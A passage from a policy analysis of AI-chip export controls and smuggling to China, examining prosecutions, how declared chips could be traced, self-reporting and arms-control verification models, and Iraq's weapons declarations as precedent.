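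The softer wording probably makes little practical difference. A user could in theory rebut the presumption by showing that the designer and the factory had licences, but they almost certainly didn't. *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, a client note from the law firm Crowell, treats the guidance as a ban on using, selling, financing or servicing these chips, for foreigners as well as Americans. The ordinary licence exceptions don't help, because General Prohibition 10 requires a separate waiver. The guidance makes one concession, which is that BIS will not pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely to test what it can do.

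The guidance is probably still in force. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Bureau of Industry and Security guidance on application of general prohibition 10*, lists it as adopted and records no later step. The named chips are now a generation old, but BIS called its list illustrative. The newer Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, which gives it a TPP of roughly 8,000, above the 4,800 at which the strictest tier of the chip controls starts.

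To establish a breach of General Prohibition 10, BIS must show that someone knew of the violation and did something with the chip. Lichtenbaum argues that the guidance effectively establishes knowledge for Chinese AI chips. A site-level declaration would provide much of the evidence for the second element, because it would record which organisation was running how many Ascends and where.

BIS has also suggested that it reads the rule very broadly. According to Lichtenbaum, its officials have told industry groups that the rule covers a company that exports a part for someone else to build into a server containing an Ascend, and a company that updates software supporting the chip. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear, since a company that sells a power supply arguably isn't doing anything to the chip. If BIS is right, though, a German cable maker or a Californian software company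 might be breaking American law at each declared Ascend site. These companies can now say that they don't know what is in a customer's data centre, but they couldn't say so for long if BIS had the addresses and wrote to them.

A declaration would mainly help BIS choose targets that depend on foreign suppliers and so have something to lose. BIS hardly needs one to find a first target, because Chinese state companies buy Ascends openly and Huawei advertises them. None of the main prosecutions concerns the use of an Ascend, and with a million or more of the chips in service, BIS could not punish every user.

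### Tracing one chip from China to a broker

The person who sold smuggled Nvidia chips, by contrast, may live within reach of US law enforcement. The indictment in the Supermicro case, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, mentions enough paperwork to show how enforcers might trace such chips.

If China declared a B200 in a Shenzhen data centre and gave its serial number, Nvidia could look up which server maker had bought the chip. The server maker could match the chip to a server, and the server to an order. The order would name the first buyer, say a company in Southeast Asia, and the file would include that company's statement that it would use the servers itself. Within days, and without leaving the United States, investigators could have a statement placing the server in Southeast Asia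 and a Chinese government declaration placing it in Shenzhen.

A single serial number could also lead enforcers to orders for thousands of other servers. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that one company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. At $300,000 each, that is more than 8,000 servers, containing tens of thousands of chips.

The next steps are slower because the first buyer's records are abroad. Its warehouse and shipping company would have records of when the server left, and its bank would have records of who paid. US enforcers would need help from the local government or from someone inside the company. In another case, a man prosecutors call a co-conspirator told a Malaysian official that a shipment of 27 servers had gone to a buyer in China. Bank transfers can also connect a foreign buyer to an American dealer, whose accounts US enforcers can easily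 subpoena.

The broker may not appear in any of these records. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors rely on encrypted messages in which brokers and company insiders allegedly discussed how many servers to order and where in China to send them. Investigators usually get such messages by seizing a phone or persuading a participant to cooperate.

| Record | Who holds it | What it would show | Who could face charges |
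|---|---|---|---|
| Declared serial number and address | Beijing, the treaty body and perhaps Washington | That the chip is in China | The site's operator, if it came within reach of an American court |
| Chip sales record | Nvidia | Which server maker bought the chip | Normally nobody |
| Order and end-user statement | The server maker | Who bought the server, and where the buyer promised to keep it | Employees who knew that the promise was false |
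| Warehouse, freight and bank records | The first buyer, its shipping company and its bank | When the server left, and who paid | The buyer's managers, and shippers who knew the destination |
| Messages | The participants' phones and accounts | Who arranged the deal and what they knew | The broker |

A register would also have helped with inspections. Supermicro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers during an audit in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors allege that the staff were looking at non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China. An auditor with access to a Chinese register could have checked whether it listed the same serial numbers. But labels are weak identification, so the register would need to record the numbers stored electronically in the chips.

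The trace has gaps. A server maker may know which server it sold but not which chips a later owner put in it. If the first buyer resold its servers in good faith, investigators would have to start again with the next owner.

### The main prosecutions

The cases so far give a reasonable idea of whom a trace would reach. Most of the sums in the table are still allegations.

| Case | Alleged or admitted sum | Charges | Position in early December 2026 |
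|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Servers worth $2.5 billion bought for diversion (alleged) | Conspiracy to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s exported or nearly exported (admitted) | Smuggling and unlawful export | Owner and company pleaded guilty; two other men charged |
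| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 B300 servers, of which 74 reached China (alleged) | Breach of trust and document forgery | Nine people indicted |
| Greg Lui | More than $300 million of servers (alleged) | Conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money | Arrested on 1 October |

The Supermicro case is by far the largest. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, an outside broker. They allege that servers worth at least $510 million went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone. The export-control charge carries up to 20 years in prison, and the other two charges carry up to five years each. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro and describe its compliance team as a target of the deception.

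Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The plea covered four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). According to EconoTimes, Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and sentencing will be in September 2027. This cooperation may help investigators more than the conviction, because a broker knows who the Chinese customers were. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Prosecutors believe Chang is living in Taiwan.

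The clearest conviction is that of Alan Hao Hsu, a Texan, and his company, Hao Global. They pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips over about seven months, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Dallas Express' *Houston Man Pleads Guilty in $160M Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Ring* reports that they had received more than $50 million in transfers from China and that the authorities seized another $50 million in hardware and cash. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors also charged two men, Gong and Yuan, and accuse them of conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and of an AI company in China, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). That case therefore already implicates a Chinese customer, or at least some of its staff.

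The Taiwanese indictment of August 2026 matters because it doesn't depend on American law. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Keelung accuse eight people of breach of trust and forging documents, and a ninth of siphoning funds from a distributor. One defendant, an Nvidia manager in Taiwan whom prosecutors call the key figure, allegedly authorised the release of the chips. *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) describes this as the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. According to *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (ABC News, 2026), prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for the manager and three others, and customs officers stopped the last 56 servers before they left. Supermicro says its cooperation led to the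 arrest of two of its former employees.

If Taiwan can use ordinary fraud law, so can Singapore, Malaysia or Japan. Even if Washington promised not to prosecute, they all still could. They might never see a Chinese register, but American officials could give them a name without saying where it came from.

Greg Lui's case is the newest and the least tested. The Department of Justice announced his arrest in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Lui owns a small computer company near Los Angeles, which received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024, according to the account of the indictment in Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026). In one alleged deal, Lui paid $7.6 million for 27 servers, or about $280,000 each. At that price,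 $300 million would buy more than a thousand servers. Lui faces up to 20 years in prison on each conspiracy charge and up to ten for smuggling.

Defendants in smaller cases can be ordinary people. The Department of Justice's *US Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested* describes charges in Florida against four people living in the United States, one of them on a student visa. Gerut reports that the network allegedly shipped 400 A100s and that authorities stopped two further attempts. In a March 2026 case, prosecutors accuse three men of trying to order hundreds of servers for China. The seller's compliance checks blocked the first purchase, and the second also failed. A declaration could not have helped with these failed deals, because the servers never reached China.

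### Who stands to lose

The owners of smuggled chips in China have little reason to fear arrest unless they travel abroad. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, and Beijing would not hand over a company's managers for breaking a foreign law it rejects. In December 2018, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at Vancouver airport at Washington's request, in a case about sanctions on Iran. She spent almost three years in Canada before reaching a deal with US prosecutors.

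Commercial penalties are a more serious threat. A company on the Entity List would find it harder to buy controlled American goods, including licensed H200s if those sales resume. It might also lose access to rented chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that its controls could apply to chips supplied to cloud companies that train AI models for Chinese customers, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. The November 2026 rule turned that warning into a licence requirement for large volumes. BIS can now refuse a licence for a data centre in Malaysia or attach conditions to it, and it could reasonably ask whether the Chinese tenant had declared a few thousand H100s in China.

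Foreign finance is the third weak point. General Prohibition 10 covers financing an illicit item, so a bank in Singapore that lent money against a Chinese data centre would take a legal risk once it learned that the building was full of H100s. Most banks would probably refuse such a loan before BIS asked them to, because the interest wouldn't be worth a dispute with American regulators.

These penalties would hurt some organisations much more than others. A military university has little left to lose. BIS put the Harbin Institute of Technology on the Entity List in 2020, for example, and it continued to acquire restricted chips. A small company that rents out servers in one Chinese city may have no foreign suppliers or lenders to lose. A large internet company with overseas data centres and foreign shareholders would be badly exposed. Such companies also have the most influence over the Chinese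 government's decisions, and if the government consulted industry before signing, they would probably object most strongly.

Intermediaries abroad, by contrast, can go to prison but have no say in what China declares. Beijing probably doesn't care much what happens to a dealer in Houston, but it should care what the dealer can tell prosecutors. Sun's plea agreement is a reminder that each arrested broker may identify the Chinese customers and the suppliers who still serve them. A declaration could therefore close a working supply route even if Washington never punished a Chinese company. Future brokers would also charge more for the risk of appearing in the next declaration.

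### Staff and time

BIS has never had enough people to follow up all the leads it gets. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) attributes this to a small budget and outdated technology, and doubts that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for 2027 would be enough. That request would pay for 1,077 posts and, according to Gerut, double the workforce devoted to export controls. Congress had already approved an extra $44 million, part of it for enforcement.

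A register would save BIS a lot of work, because finding where a diverted chip has gone is usually the hard part. Avellar proposes locating chips through remote video inspections, or by timing how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a known location. Avellar notes that these methods could later be used to monitor international AI agreements.

A complete register would produce many leads, but probably a manageable number. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 466,000 chips into China by the end of 2025. The alleged first buyer in the Supermicro case handled servers that would hold roughly 67,000 chips. If the typical first buyer were a tenth of that size, the register would point to about 70 companies. The five American cases that EconoTimes reviewed have 14 defendants in total. Prosecutors would have to choose which leads to pursue, and would presumably start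 with the biggest networks and the ones still operating.

Delays would also help the smugglers. A defence lawyer quoted by Gerut expects most cases now under investigation to take several years to produce charges. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 to sales to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021. Most federal crimes must be charged within five years, so a chip that left a warehouse in late 2022 may be useless as evidence against its seller after late 2027. The time limit wouldn't protect the chip's current owner, because each use is arguably a new violation.

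### Whether a declaration would stand up in court

No American court seems to have decided whether prosecutors could use a foreign government's arms-control declaration against a smuggler. The first obstacle would be the rule against hearsay, which normally excludes out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert. An exception for public records can cover foreign ones, but a judge can reject a record that looks unreliable, and the defence would point out that China had strong reasons to misreport. Defendants also have a constitutional right to cross-examine the witnesses against them, and would argue that this includes whoever compiled the declaration. Prosecutors could reply that Chinese officials compiled it for a treaty rather than a trial, and that argument might well succeed.

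Even if a judge admitted the register, it would prove only that a certain chip was in China, not who sent it there. A criminal conviction also requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully, which a seller who believed a false end-user statement did not do. Messages are better evidence of wilfulness. In one exchange that Gerut quotes from court records, a defendant assures his partner that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". A judge might exclude such evidence too, and EconoTimes reports that a judge in one of the five cases has excluded key evidence.

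The US government might not want to produce the register in court anyway. Officials who cared about the agreement would object, because this would reveal confidential treaty data to the defence and perhaps to the public, and China could respond by refusing to file the next update.

Investigators could still use the register before trial. They can rely on hearsay to get a search warrant, and a grand jury can rely on it to indict. Once investigators had the first buyer's emails, they could build the case on those instead of the declaration. The government can add a company to the Entity List without a trial. The declaration's weakness as evidence would therefore give brokers only a little protection and Chinese companies almost none.

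### Enforcement as a bargaining chip

Beijing's best reason to worry less is that Washington often gives up enforcement for something it wants more. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that BIS held back export-control measures against China during the 2025 tariff talks, and former officials complained that the administration was bargaining with national security. Days after Meng's arrest in 2018, Trump said he would intervene in the case if it helped secure a trade deal. If Washington had just signed an AI agreement with China, it would have an even stronger motive not to wreck it by punishing violations that China's declaration revealed.

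The H200 shows how quickly the policy can change. The Wire China points out that the Justice Department announced the Hao Global case on the same day in December 2025 that Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Hsu had just pleaded guilty to smuggling that chip. The new policy didn't help him, because a licence for future sales doesn't excuse earlier ones. A company that declared H200s from 2024 would therefore still be admitting to an offence.

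Prosecutors have also kept pursuing smuggling cases during the diplomacy. They arrested Lui days after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, and Sun pleaded guilty a week later. Talks may have delayed some new controls, but there is little sign that they have protected individual smugglers, whose cases go through the courts and get less attention from presidents.

Congress is harder to bargain with than the White House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up 21 bills in a single session in April 2026, and Gerut counts eight more in Congress on advanced AI and export controls. If China admitted in a declaration to having several hundred thousand smuggled chips, members of Congress would demand to know what BIS was doing about them, and a president who had promised Beijing restraint would have to defend that promise in public.

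## Models of when a violator reports honestly

Whether China would declare its smuggled chips depends on how the harm from an honest declaration compares with the risk of being caught lying. Economists have studied this choice for polluters and criminals, and political scientists have studied similar problems in arms control. Applied to chips, their models suggest that China would probably declare the chips it thought Washington already knew about and hide some of the rest.

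### When honesty is cheaper

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, asked when people will report their own offences. In their model, an offender who reports pays a fixed penalty, r, and the authorities don't investigate further. One who stays silent faces an inspection with probability p and, if the inspection uncovers the offence, pays a larger penalty, s. An offender who cares only about the average cost will report if:

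r ≤ p × s

Suppose a factory has spilled chemicals, the fine is $100,000, and an inspector has a one in five chance of finding out. The factory will report the spill if doing so reduces the fine to $20,000 or less. The regulator then saves the cost of inspecting those who confess. If the reduced fine is exactly $20,000, the offer doesn't encourage spills, because polluters still pay the same on average.

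The condition for a state is similar. Let S be the harm that an honest declaration would do to China, p the chance that Washington discovers a false one, and F the cost to China if it does. F includes losing the agreement, any new sanctions and the exposure of the hidden chips themselves. China declares everything if:

S < p × F

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers here are invented. If S is 20, p is 0.25 and F is 60, China loses 15 on average by lying and 20 by reporting honestly, so it hides its smuggled chips. China would do better to report honestly if Washington could cut S to 5. If S stayed at 20, Washington would have to raise p above one third or F above 80.

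Cutting S that far would lower smugglers' expected loss from 15 to 5, which would give them more reason to keep smuggling if they thought the same leniency would apply to future shipments. Washington would therefore want to limit any leniency to chips that arrived before a fixed date.

S is also harder to control than a fine. Even if the US government kept a promise not to punish anyone, its officials would still know that SMIC's yield was low or that a particular broker was supplying Huawei with memory, so some of the harm would remain.

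Another difference is that a treaty's inspectors would keep checking after China had declared. An honest declaration could then still lead to an accusation of lying, for example if the number of chips was far below Epoch AI's estimate. Call the chance of such a mistake q. Honesty now costs S + q × F, and the condition becomes:

S < (p − q) × F

A one in ten chance of a false accusation lowers the most harm China would accept from 15 to 9. American intelligence that raised suspicion without being accurate could therefore make China less honest.

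Kaplow and Shavell also worked out how often to inspect when offences vary in seriousness. The authorities should look hardest at people who admit nothing and leave alone those who admit the worst offence. If the maximum penalty is 60 and the penalty for reporting the worst offence is 15, the inspection rate for someone who reports an offence with penalty r is:

(15 − r) ÷ (60 − r)

That is 25 percent for someone who reports nothing, about 13 percent for someone who reports a lesser offence with a penalty of 8, and zero for someone who reports the worst offence. Under a chip agreement, inspectors could similarly inspect China less if it admitted more smuggling. But this rule would be hard to follow, because enforcing a limit on computing power requires continued monitoring of large stocks of chips, however honestly a state declared them.

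### What Washington already knows

Prior American intelligence lowers S and raises p. If Washington already knew about half of the smuggled chips, a declaration would reveal less new information, so S might fall from 20 to 10. A declaration that left out the known chips would be obviously false, so p might rise from 0.25 to 0.5. The average loss from lying would then be 30, three times the loss from honesty.

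This is probably the best theoretical support for the view that the danger is overstated, since much of the smuggling is already public. Kaplow and Shavell similarly conclude that the police should offer a large discount for confessing when they have little evidence and a small one when they have a lot. To get an honest report, they must reduce the penalty by at least s × (1 − p), where s is the penalty and p is the chance that a violator who doesn't report is punished anyway. With a penalty of 60, the minimum reduction is 45 when p is 0.25 but only 30 when p is 0.5. Washington would therefore need to offer less protection if it already knew more.

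But China acts on what it thinks Washington knows. If China believed that p, the chance of getting caught, was 0.25 when it was really 0.5, it would file a false declaration and have an even chance of getting caught. And if Washington has found half of the chips and China can guess which half, China has no reason to declare the rest.

### Monitoring that reveals too much

The harm a declaration does to China depends on whether Washington would use the information against it, and Washington may not be able to make a believable promise of restraint. This is the central problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). In its model, one state can arm in secret and another can respond with sanctions, an arms race or war. Both would save money by agreeing that the first will not arm. The second state has to see enough to catch cheating, but if it sees too much, it may do better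 by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it has learned.

Let τ be the chance that monitoring detects cheating in a given period, which rises as the monitored state opens up. An agreement needs a τ that satisfies:

τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

The lower limit is the least openness that would deter cheating, and it rises with the temptation to cheat. The upper limit is the most openness at which the monitoring state would still rather keep the agreement than exploit the information. If the lower limit is above the upper one, no agreement is possible, even though both states would gain from one. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if openness revealed only cheating, some level of it would always support an agreement, however strong the temptation.

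For chips, the level of openness roughly corresponds to the detail of the declaration. Suppose the agreement is worth 15 to Washington, and that declarations have these invented effects:

| Detail of the declaration | Chance of detecting cheating | Washington's gain from using the information against China |
|---|---|---|
| National total | 10% | 1 |
| Count by model | 40% | 8 |
| Count by site | 65% | 12 |
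| Serial numbers | 85% | 25 |

If the United States needs at least a 60 percent chance of detecting cheating, the only workable declaration is a count of chips at each site. A less detailed declaration would make detection too unlikely, and serial numbers would be worth more to American enforcers than the agreement. There is no agreement that both sides can trust if the United States needs an 80 percent chance.

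Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse when a state keeps other secrets in the same place as the weapons it must show. Inspectors can sometimes look at a missile without seeing the radar next to it, but smuggled chips are both the secret and the objects inspectors come to count. The trade-off is also worse for closed societies, which have more left to reveal, and for technology that is hard to distinguish from its civilian equivalent. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states also don't want an agreement to restrict valuable civilian uses. The same H100 can recommend products to shoppers or help design a weapon, so inspectors might have to ask about its use as well as its location.

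A state can be as reluctant to reveal weakness as wrongdoing. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how small its military stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". China's production records could reveal a similar weakness if they showed large numbers of Ascend processors waiting for memory.

States can avoid the trade-off by limiting only what they can already see. The naval treaties of the same period needed no inspections because they covered large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. An agreement that covered only the largest data centres, which satellites can find, might require much less of China than one that covered every small cluster. But satellites can't identify the chips inside, so this approach would work better for limiting the size of sites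 than for limiting computing power.

The model is probably too optimistic for chips in one respect, because Coe and Vaynman assume that exploiting the information ends the agreement. Washington could exploit a declaration quietly, by putting a company on the Entity List for an apparently unrelated reason or by asking a foreign government to look into a broker. If Beijing couldn't prove the connection, Washington could keep both the agreement and the benefit. But if China had to update the declaration every few months, Washington would have a reason not to exploit it, because Beijing could stop sending accurate updates once it grew suspicious.

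### The disclosure dilemma

Washington could try to make China more honest by showing Beijing how much the US already knew, but it might lose its sources by doing so. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to reveal other states' violations but stay silent to protect their sources and methods. If US officials revealed that they had read a Shenzhen broker's messages, other brokers would change how they communicated. If the information came from a data centre employee, that person could go to prison.

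This lowers the p that matters to China, the chance that Washington both discovers a lie and is willing to act on it. If Washington discovered a quarter of false declarations but acted on only three in five of those, this p would be 0.15. In the earlier example, the expected loss from lying would fall from 15 to 9.

Carnegie and Carson found that states shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, after it became better at protecting what they gave it. A chip agency might also receive more intelligence if it could investigate an American tip without passing it on to China. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make this difficult because its rule on sharing everything with both governments, read literally, would cover the tip.

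Carnegie and Carson note in a draft of their book *Secrets in Global Governance* that the state holding sensitive information can also be the suspected violator. Such a state may want to reveal the details to clear its name, but others may then change their behaviour in ways that hurt it. Beijing, for instance, might like to release records proving that most of its Nvidia chips were lawful purchases, but those records could lead Washington to close a supply route or a foreign bank to drop a customer.

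China can't easily solve this by publishing a summary without the sensitive details. Carnegie and Carson point out that outsiders discount bare conclusions from a government with a stake in the matter. They add that disclosure does little damage when the information is out of date or would soon leak anyway. On that reasoning, China could safely be fairly open about A100s that a defunct network smuggled in during 2023, but not about B200s that arrived last month.

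One of their cases shows how hard silence can be to interpret. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to give details of its companies' costs, saying that competitors would benefit. The European Union couldn't tell whether South Korea was hiding an unfair subsidy or protecting genuine business secrets.

### Why silence might not give China away

Two 1981 papers argue that silence of this kind should be useless. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller can keep quiet about the number but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If the label promises at least six apples, the buyer should assume there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer should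 assume the box is empty. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them. The buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

If China had no smuggled chips, it would want to prove it. Silence would then imply that it had some, so if it had only 10,000, it would want to prove that too, to avoid suspicion that it had more. The same reasoning applies at each higher number, so China would stay silent only in the worst case. Economists call this unravelling. If this argument held, China would gain nothing by refusing to file a declaration or leaving parts of it blank.

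It fails if disclosure is costly for reasons other than the bad news itself. Suppose the number of smuggled chips could be anything from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood, and China suffers in proportion to the number that Washington believes it has. Disclosure also has a fixed cost, c, because the declaration reveals data-centre addresses and factory yields. There will be a cutoff, t, at which China is indifferent. Disclosing costs it t + c. If it stays silent, Washington assumes the average of the numbers above the cutoff, which is (t + 100) ÷ 2. Setting the two equal gives:

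t = 100 − 2c

If the fixed cost of disclosing is 10, China discloses its number of smuggled chips whenever that number is below 80. If the cost is 30, it discloses only numbers below 40. At 50 or more it never discloses, even if it has no smuggled chips, so Washington learns nothing from its silence.

Unravelling also requires claims that the other side can check. Inspectors can't count the H100s in a warehouse they don't know about, so they can't tell a false statement that China has no undeclared chips from a true one. The argument is therefore much stronger for the contents of a declared data centre, where China could invite inspectors, than for chips at hidden sites.

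In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box. US officials can't assume that the Chinese government knows how many chips its companies have, because it may not have a full list. A blank entry in the declaration might mean only that Chinese officials had no data.

*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) argues that companies may prefer to say nothing when they are unsure what their audience wants to hear. Beijing may be similarly unsure how Washington would react to a declaration. High Ascend output, for example, might persuade one American official to relax the controls and another to tighten them.

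A strong penalty for omissions could even make silence reassuring. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) is a model of companies that risk lawsuits if they hide unfavourable information. This risk makes them announce good news less often. According to the paper, stricter rules can also be an efficient way to draw out information, particularly when it is commercially sensitive. Under a chip agreement with a high F, Washington might reasonably read a blank entry as "none". But no court could enforce a judgment against China as it could against a company.

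### Why a partial declaration is likely

China could declare some of its smuggled chips and omit the rest. Suppose it has three groups of them. American investigators have probably found group A already. Group B sits in ordinary commercial data centres. Group C belongs to military institutions or came through a smuggling route that still works. China would lose 2 by declaring A, 6 by declaring B and 12 by declaring C, so S for all three is still 20. The chance that Washington would notice an omitted group is 60 percent for A, 20 percent for B and 5 percent for C. F is 60 whether Washington catches one omission or several.

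| What China declares | Cost of disclosure | Chance of getting caught | Expected penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 20 | 0% | 0 | 20 |
| A and B | 8 | 5% | 3 | 11 |
| A only | 2 | 24% | 14 | 16 |
| Nothing | 0 | 70% | 42 | 42 |

China does best by declaring A and B and hiding C. It would declare C only if its loss from doing so fell below 3, the chance of discovery rose above 20 percent, or the penalty F rose above 240. Quadrupling F to reach that level is hardly realistic, since F already includes the end of the agreement. Washington would have a better chance of getting C declared if it reduced what China loses by disclosing, or improved its intelligence about the few places where China would most want to hide chips.

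The result depends on the United States treating any lie as a serious breach. If it punished each omission in proportion to the number of chips left out, small omissions would carry only a small penalty and China would probably hide more. If it threatened to leave the agreement over a few hundred chips, China might doubt the threat.

A partial declaration could still be useful. If group C were a tenth of the smuggled chips, omitting it would barely affect a limit on the country's total computing power. The omission would matter much more under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which covers clusters as small as 16 H100s. American enforcers would also learn least about the smuggling they most wanted to stop, because group C contains the chips that arrived through a working route.

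China could also be honest about how many Nvidia chips it has but record some H100s as H800s, which have the same computing power and which it could have bought lawfully. This would understate the number of chips that lawful purchases can't explain. An inspector who tested the chips could catch the mislabeling, so it would be safer for China at sites that inspectors were unlikely to visit.

### When companies know more than Beijing

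These calculations treat China as a single actor that knows which chips it has and bears all the consequences. In reality, the company knows which chips it owns, Beijing signs the declaration, and the broker abroad may go to prison, so each weighs the risks and benefits separately.

Suppose a cloud company has 3,000 smuggled H100s. If it reports them to Beijing, it expects American sanctions and lost customers to cost it 10. If it hides them, there is a 20 percent chance that Beijing finds out and imposes a penalty of 30, for an expected cost of 6. The company therefore hides the chips, and Beijing's declaration is false even if an honest one would have been better for China. Beijing could make reporting the better choice for the company by raising the penalty above 50, inspecting more often or compensating companies that come forward.

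When many companies report, some errors are almost inevitable. If 50 companies held smuggled chips and each independently had a 95 percent chance of reporting them accurately, there would be about an 8 percent chance that all 50 did. Some errors would be innocent. Kaplow and Shavell mention that a company may not report a violation because it doesn't know that a chemical it uses is regulated. A Chinese company that bought A100s from a distributor may similarly not know whether they were smuggled or stockpiled. This is one reason to ask companies only for the model and number of their chips, which they can check.

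Washington would struggle to tell these errors from deliberate concealment. If it punished all of them, q would rise towards p, and Beijing would gain little from honesty. If it always accepted ignorance as an excuse, Beijing could hide chips and blame the companies.

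## Past declarations that exposed secret suppliers

Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria have each had to declare weapons programmes that they built in secret, usually with foreign parts. All five left something important out of their first declaration, much as the models of self-reporting predict. It is less clear whether honesty would have served them better. Libya gained the most from confessing, but eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader. Governments also made some effort to protect the foreign companies that appeared in these declarations, mostly companies from their own countries.

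### Iraq's purchases

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Trade sanctions would stay until inspectors had verified that the weapons were gone. A UN commission called UNSCOM, and later its successor, UNMOVIC, handled inspections for everything except nuclear weapons. Their inspectors relied heavily on purchasing records, because Iraq had bought about 95 percent of the ingredients for its chemical weapons abroad. If they knew how much Iraq had imported, they could subtract what it had used or destroyed and ask where the rest was. An American official looking for smuggled chips would do a similar subtraction.

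UNMOVIC's *Iraq’s procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005) counts more than 200 foreign suppliers of important equipment and materials up to 1990, about 80 branches of foreign banks and dozens of shipping companies. When other governments began to control these exports in the 1980s, Iraq turned to front companies, false end-user certificates and brokers in third countries. Prosecutors say Nvidia servers reach China today in roughly the same way.

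At first Iraq declared only what it thought the inspectors already knew. In the spring of 1991 Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, told the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration, "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already." In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) attributes this to a rational fear that any new admission would bring new punishment. Pauly calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma, in which anything a state does to make its threats more believable also makes it harder to believe that the state will stop once the other side complies.

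The inspectors got many of the suppliers' names anyway. In one case they found the original packaging of bacterial growth media, traced the seller and learned how much Iraq had bought. They used the figures to press Iraq about its biological weapons programme, parts of which it admitted in 1995. Another supplier gave them the quantity and serial numbers of the missiles it had sold, which they needed to check whether any were missing. Iraq also volunteered names, often of companies the inspectors had never heard of, because it knew that some suppliers had talked but not what they had said.

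This complicates Pauly's advice, which is to show a suspected violator what you know so that confessing seems safer. Iraq tended to admit whatever inspectors could prove, but it disclosed more when it was unsure how much they could prove. Washington might therefore get the fullest Chinese declaration by showing Beijing some of its evidence without revealing how much more it had.

Iraq gained little from its most honest period. When Kamil defected to Jordan in August 1995, the government didn't know what he would reveal, so it planted a large collection of documents it had been hiding on his chicken farm and then handed them over. A 2004 CIA review, which Pauly describes, concluded that Iraq had genuinely been trying to come clean. At the time, American analysts took the handover as proof that Iraq was good at hiding things. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected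 the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Saddam had already told his advisers that he could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and in 1998 he stopped cooperating.

Iraq had also secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in 1991, along with the records that could have proved it. Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, described one resulting gap to the Security Council. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, but an air force document showed only 13,000. The other 6,500 could have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. After the invasion that March, American teams found no stockpiles. A Chinese company that threw away broken A100s without keeping records could leave a similar gap, and Washington might be just as suspicious.

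The same speech shows how an honest entry can count against the state that makes it. Blix reported that Iraq had imported 380 rocket engines in breach of UN sanctions. They were most likely for its Al Samoud 2 missile. In February he noted that Iraq itself had declared both the engines and the missile to UNMOVIC. The inspectors ruled that the missile exceeded the permitted range and that the engines converted for it were banned too. Iraq began destroying the missiles on 1 March, less than three weeks before the war. The American government had probably decided to invade by then regardless, so it would be wrong to blame the declaration for the war, but Iraq clearly got no credit for declaring the engines and the missile.

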